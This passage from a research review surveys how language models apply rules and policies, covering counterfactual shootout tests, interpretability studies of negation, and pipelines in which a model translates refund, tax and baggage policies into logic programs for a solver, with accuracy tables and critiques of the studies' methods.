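Swapping a dozen symbols at once is an extreme test. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, changed only one or two things about a penalty shootout. Each team takes five shots, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In some versions a miss, rather than a hit, scores a point, or the team with the lowest score wins. Others award ice cream instead of points, or have the players shoot a net at a ball.

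Across 14 models, average accuracy was 96.4% with ordinary rules, 95.2% when the lowest score won and 90.7% when misses scored. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, made no mistakes under any of the rules. Accuracy fell from 81% to 48% for the weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, when misses scored.

A model that ignored the change and simply counted hits would score about 25%. Every shot has an even chance of going in, so the two teams tie in 252 out of 1,024 matches. Counting misses instead leaves ties unchanged and reverses every other result, so the model would be right only about the ties. Gemma scored 48%, well above that, so it can't have counted hits every time.

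Albright and colleagues acknowledge that the errors do not show a bias toward real-world rules, since a model "can be wrong by chance". They could test for this bias by counting how many wrong answers name the team that would have won under real-world rules.

They also report that average scores fell from 94.6% to 81.8% when the prompt included three solved examples. But they drew this experiment's questions from the half that models had found hardest, which could account for some or all of the drop. Scores fell about as much on the ordinary rules as on most of the altered ones.

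Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning models have little trouble with a single reversed rule in a very simple task, but that many reversed meanings can still mislead some of them. Prior knowledge also does little to explain errors about invented things, such as the objects in the DeReLab conversations.

### What researchers have seen inside the models

Researchers can narrow down the cause of an error by changing a model's internal activity. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

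*How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhou and colleagues, gives the best evidence of a shortcut that competes with a correct process. They gave six small open models 648 sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right word in 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, compared with at least 91% of the versions without negation. Yet adding negation shifted their preference toward the right word in at least 95% of cases. Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

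The shortcut therefore caused some of the errors, but about a third of the answers were still wrong without it. The researchers chose each model's best layer using the same sentences they tested it on, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers published intermediate versions, accuracy on negated sentences dropped sharply early in training and later recovered, so the shortcut may form during the early drop.

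The interventions by Yoon and colleagues leave a similar gap. They took cases where Gemma 3 12B had ignored "not" and strengthened the components that normally respond to it, but the model still repeated its original answer in 57.6% of these cases. Yoon and colleagues also found that the model processes negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting its usual replacement, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the models mainly build up a representation of the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not a gas".

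Even a clear causal effect may not carry over to other sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that switching off certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) made GPT-2 Small less sensitive to negation on one set of sentences but more sensitive on another. The paper used GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, because it is small enough to analyze completely.

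Work on rules is at an earlier stage. *A Implies B* (2024) identified attention heads that, in small logic problems, locate the rule a question is about. Interfering with what these heads respond to made the model's answers worse, which is consistent with the model picking the wrong rule. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses patching to distinguish heads that read the facts, heads that match them to a rule's conditions, and heads that select the rule.

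These experiments cover negation and the selection of ordinary rules, but not default rules with exceptions, and none of them measured the internal state of a leading closed model. The claim that a model grants a refund because it overlooked the clearance rule is therefore based only on the model's answers. Researchers could test the claim in an open model by comparing its internal state on prompts with and without that rule. If the rule left almost no trace when the model wrongly granted the refund, the model would have overlooked it, while a strong trace would suggest that the model registered the rule but failed to let it override the others.

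## Having a solver apply the rules

A model that answers from the text of a policy has to find the rules, apply them and combine the results, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps. Several research groups have therefore used a solver to combine the results. A language model translates the rules and facts into a formal language, and the solver computes what follows. The solver won't skip a rule or a step in a chain of rules, but it works only with the translation, so any mistake in it carries over into the answer.

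### From a customer's message to a decision

Nair and colleagues call their version of this method policy-as-logic. Once per policy, a strong model translates the policy into an answer set program and writes a form that lists the facts the program needs. For each question, another model fills in the form without seeing the policy, and the solver clingo runs the program.

For the refund policy, the form would ask whether the item is within 30 days, opened, defective or from the clearance shelf. Suppose a customer writes that she bought a kettle two weeks ago, took it out of its box and found that the switch didn't work. The model turns her message into three facts:

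```
within_30_days(kettle).
opened(kettle).
defective(kettle).
```

The solver combines them with the program from the first section:

```
refundable(X) :- within_30_days(X), not blocked(X).
blocked(X)    :- opened(X), not defective(X).
blocked(X)    :- clearance(X).
```

Neither rule for `blocked` succeeds, because the kettle is defective and no fact puts it on the clearance shelf. The only answer set therefore contains `refundable(kettle)`. The model had to recognize a dead switch as a defect, but it didn't have to work out how the rules interact.

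### One wrong exception, applied every time

Suppose the translating model had let a defect lift the bar on clearance items too:

```
blocked(X)    :- clearance(X), not defective(X).
```

The program still gives the right answer in 14 of the 16 possible cases. The other two involve a recent, defective clearance item, either sealed or opened, for which the program grants a refund that the policy forbids. It makes this mistake every time, so repeating the question would never reveal it. A tester who tried a defective item and a clearance item separately would also miss it.

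Inconsistent names can cause similar errors. If the rule uses `not faulty(X)` but the form produces `defective(kettle)`, the solver never finds a faulty kettle, so it refuses every opened one, even if it is defective.

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) found errors like this in translations of an Australian telecommunications code. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The models created conditions for complying with those clauses, but nothing in their translations of the clauses made the conditions true, so under the translated rules a supplier could never close a complaint that way. The models also gave one condition several names, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`.

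Experts had written 52 rules for the same passages, and the best setups fully reproduced 36 of them. Some differences were harmless, because a model might split one expert rule into several. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3, labeled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. But Horner and colleagues left out the ranking that decides which rule applies when two conflict, since their text rarely needed one. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well models translate long exception chains.

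A translation that differs from an expert's is not always wrong, because even experts translate the same law differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When each coder chose their own terms, only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on terms, 26% to 53% did.

### Four models with the same program

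For their tests, Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four policies. Four open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then extracted the facts. The table gives the range of these models' scores and the average number of tokens per question. The direct answers came from prompts without worked examples.

| Policy | Direct answers | With the solver | Tokens, direct | Tokens, solver |
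|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 1% to 38% | 61% to 100% | 11,684 | 1,175 |
| Basketball trades | 25% to 39% | 36% to 50% | 21,846 | 2,879 |
| Income tax | 0% to 7% | 31% | 9,816 | 4,143 |
| Workplace conduct | 95% to 96% | 93% to 97% | 502 | 975 |

With the solver, GPT-OSS-120B got all 300 baggage fees right. The solver also found two or three answer sets for 94 of the 300 questions, which showed that the policy is ambiguous about which bags are free.

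The tax result is more worrying. Each of the four models solved 58, 28 and 7 problems out of 100 at the three levels of difficulty. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes in reading the facts, so the program they shared probably caused the failures. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. The faulty limit in the answer key affects only 27 of the 300 problems, too few to explain each model's 207 failures.

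The very short direct answers are also a weak baseline. When Gemma 4 31B could reason first and had no solver, it solved more than twice as many of the tax problems as this pipeline did.

With the solver, rewording the questions in the same six ways that Nair and colleagues used for the workplace policy lowered accuracy by at most three points on baggage and seven on tax. Without the solver, no model got a single reworded tax question right. That result is suspicious, because GPT-OSS-120B had solved 21% of the easiest tax questions in their original wording. The researchers did not reorder or reword the policies. Reordering the finished program would make no difference to clingo, but a reworded policy might lead Claude to write a different program.

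### Vague terms and missing facts

The solver made little difference on the workplace policy. Nair and colleagues distinguish objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag, from ones that need judgment, such as whether a message is harmful. When a criterion needs judgment, the model effectively decides the case when it fills in the form. The smallest model, Granite 4.1 8B, flagged a reminder that vaping before meetings violates company policy, apparently because of the keywords, and the solver then applied the rules correctly to a wrong fact.

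Models can also get objective facts wrong. Granite treated a flight from Wuhan as a US domestic flight, and in a tax case it copied $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the result by $1,956.

Missing facts are easier to handle. The refund program treats anything unstated as false, so it denies a refund for an opened kettle if the customer doesn't say whether it works. If the form also allows "not stated", the shop can run the program twice, first assuming a defect and then assuming none. The results differ for a recent purchase from the ordinary shelf, so the clerk needs to ask whether the kettle works. The clerk doesn't need to ask about a clearance item, because both runs deny the refund. The British Nationality Act program asked its users for missing facts, and Nair and colleagues suggest adding a step that does this.

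### Translating once or for every question

Nair and colleagues translate each policy once. In DeonticBench, models instead encode both the rules and the facts in a new Prolog program for every question. Dou and colleagues considered building a reusable library of translated statutes but decided against it because a faulty translation would affect many questions and someone would have to maintain the library.

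| | Translate once | Translate for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same extracted facts give the same answer? | Always | Not necessarily |
| What does a mistranslated rule affect? | Every case that depends on it | One answer |
| When can people check the rules? | Before anyone uses them | Only by reviewing each program |
| What happens when the law changes? | Someone must update and retest the program | The next question uses the new text |

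In both designs, the solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the program.

DeonticBench gives mixed evidence on whether writing programs helps. The table shows results on its hard cases, with F1 scores for the tax statements and accuracy for the rest.

| Model and method | Tax amounts | Baggage | Tax statements (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 33.5% | 37.8% | 59.5 |
| o3, program | 44.4% | 18.5% | 32.3 |
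| o3, program after worked examples | 15.2% | 90.8% | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer | 41.2% | 6.2% | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | 21.9% | 5.7% | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program after worked examples | 21.6% | 85.8% | 28.7 |

Programs did far better on baggage problems once the models had seen examples, which may have shown the models how to choose the free bags. Programs did worse at judging tax statements. But the comparison is biased against programs, because the hard cases exclude every problem that the models reliably solved with Prolog.

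Programs failed to run more often than direct answers were unreadable, but a failed run at least shows that something went wrong. Many other programs ran and gave a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the tax amounts that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt after seeing examples. They attributed 42% of the errors to wrong facts, 31% to the wrong rule, 22% to calculations or thresholds, and only 6% to programming bugs. On housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. A solver can't correct wrong facts or wrong rules.

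Translating the rules once makes careful checking worthwhile, because the same program will decide many cases. Simpson and colleagues have experts write test cases, including unusual ones, with expected outcomes, and reject any translation that fails them. They acknowledge that no independent experts have reviewed their generated rules. Tests can miss errors that cancel out, as happened with the DeonticBench program that counted Bob twice and left out Alice. A solver can help by searching for a case where two translations give different results. The reviewer then has a specific question to settle, such as whether a defective clearance item is refundable.

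### A commercial rule engine on LegalBench

Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in their engine because they work for Aethis, which is trying it out on immigration cases. They compared it with three models on nine LegalBench tasks designed by other researchers. A model wrote the rules for each task from the task's official description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case, and the engine applied the rules.

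| | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 96 correct | 804 correct |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88 correct | 791 correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 correct | 796 correct |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 correct | 506 correct |

The researchers chose the first three tasks because these suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while developing the rules. On the random tasks, chance could explain the engine's small lead over Sonnet (p = 0.24) and possibly its lead over Opus (p = 0.053). Most of these tasks involve classifying a single clause or post, so the engine has little to combine.

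GPT-5.4's low score is mostly due to the prompt. On one contract task, it answered "yes" to nearly every question when the prompt included the standard worked examples, and it got 83 of 154 cases right. Without the examples, it got 143 right, compared with 150 for the engine.

The hearsay task is the best evidence that the engine helps. Under US law, a statement counts as hearsay only if it meets several conditions. Sonnet judged 35 of 47 cases correctly on its own and 45 with the engine. Asking Sonnet about each condition separately might have produced much of this gain without an engine, but Simpson and colleagues did not test that. For some of the nine tasks, they also gave their system legal guidance that LegalBench's standard prompts don't include.

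They estimate that one GPT-5.4 evaluation in their own benchmark costs about two cents, and that one by the engine costs almost nothing. That comparison applies only when the facts are already in a structured form. A model still has to extract them from an ordinary letter or email.

### Letting a model do part of the solver's work

Xiu and Liu avoid translating the rules because translation can introduce errors and lose information. In their pipeline, the rules stay in English and a model carries out a solver's procedure step by step. It keeps one list of statements that must be true and another of statements that could be true. When both lists stop changing, the pipeline picks an undecided statement and tries it both as true and as false.

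With the rules "refund unless replaced" and "replace unless refunded", both outcomes are possible at first. Assuming a refund rules out a replacement and gives one extension, while assuming no refund gives the other. The solver tries both assumptions, so it doesn't stop at the first extension. Stopping there is a likely cause of models' errors on such problems.

The pipeline raised accuracy by about 15% on average over ordinary prompts, which scored about 50%. But a model performs nearly every step and can get any of them wrong, so unlike a solver, the pipeline can't guarantee a correct result. It also needs a separate model call for each remaining rule in every round, which would be expensive for a long policy.

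*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver but leaves the final decision to the model. The model selects the relevant rules, summarizes them as a graph and translates them into a program. It then receives the solver's results along with the graph and the program. The system drops any rule that doesn't compile, which is risky with exceptions because a program without its clearance rule still runs and approves too many refunds. The model might use the graph to detect the omission, but it might also accept the solver's result.

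Nananukul and colleagues tested six models on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. They report an average improvement of 4.41% over the best ordinary prompt, and the average gain in their published scores is about three percentage points. The two smallest models gained about six points, while the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, gained about one, so stronger models may benefit less.

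### Letting a model look up the rules

A model can also work through a case itself and look up the rules as it goes. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file and let models search it with ordinary command-line tools and calculate in Python. They used DeonticBench's hard cases, so readers can compare the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with those for model-written programs.

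| Method | GPT-5.1, tax amounts | GPT-5.1, baggage | GPT-5.2, tax amounts | GPT-5.2, baggage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, in DeonticBench | 15.9% | 28.4% | 20.7% | 29.9% |
| Direct answer, in DAR | 54.3% | 86.3% | 30.3% | 2.5% |
| Prolog program | 44.0% | 40.2% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Prolog program after worked examples | 33.1% | 52.3% | 17.1% | 77.9% |
| Looking up the rules | 69.2% | 88.9% | 60.0% | 36.3% |

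Looking up the rules gave the best result in three of the four columns. But GPT-5.1's direct answers on baggage were right 28% of the time in one study and 86% in the other. Something besides the method, such as the prompt or the reasoning setting, evidently affects accuracy a lot, so comparisons between the two studies are unreliable.

In the DAR study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax amounts doubled when it could look up the rules. But the researchers had turned off reasoning for both GPT models. Working with tools gives a model room to write out intermediate steps, and this alone could explain part of the gain. The tax statute is also only about 6,100 tokens long and fits easily into a prompt, so the study doesn't test the long handbooks where searching should help most.

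Several weaker models did worse with the tools. On tax amounts, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% and Qwen3.5-122B from 37% to 20%. But the largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 53% to 77%, the highest tax score in the study, and Kimi K2 rose from 8% to 23%. These two gains are exceptions to Dou and colleagues' conclusion that open models lack the judgment to use such tools well.

With the tool setup behind these figures, about a quarter of the open models' attempts also counted as wrong because they ran past the ten-minute limit. When run in Claude Code instead, Qwen3.5-35B scored 37%, slightly more than it did without tools.

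Searching can also use many tokens. Qwen3.5-122B used about 401,000 tokens per question in one setup, whereas policy-as-logic used between about 1,000 and 4,100. The policy-as-logic figure excludes the work of translating and checking the rules beforehand. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day by hand. A model can produce a draft much faster, but someone still has to check it. This work can soon be worthwhile for an airline that calculates thousands of baggage fees a day, but probably not for a shop with a few disputed refunds a year.
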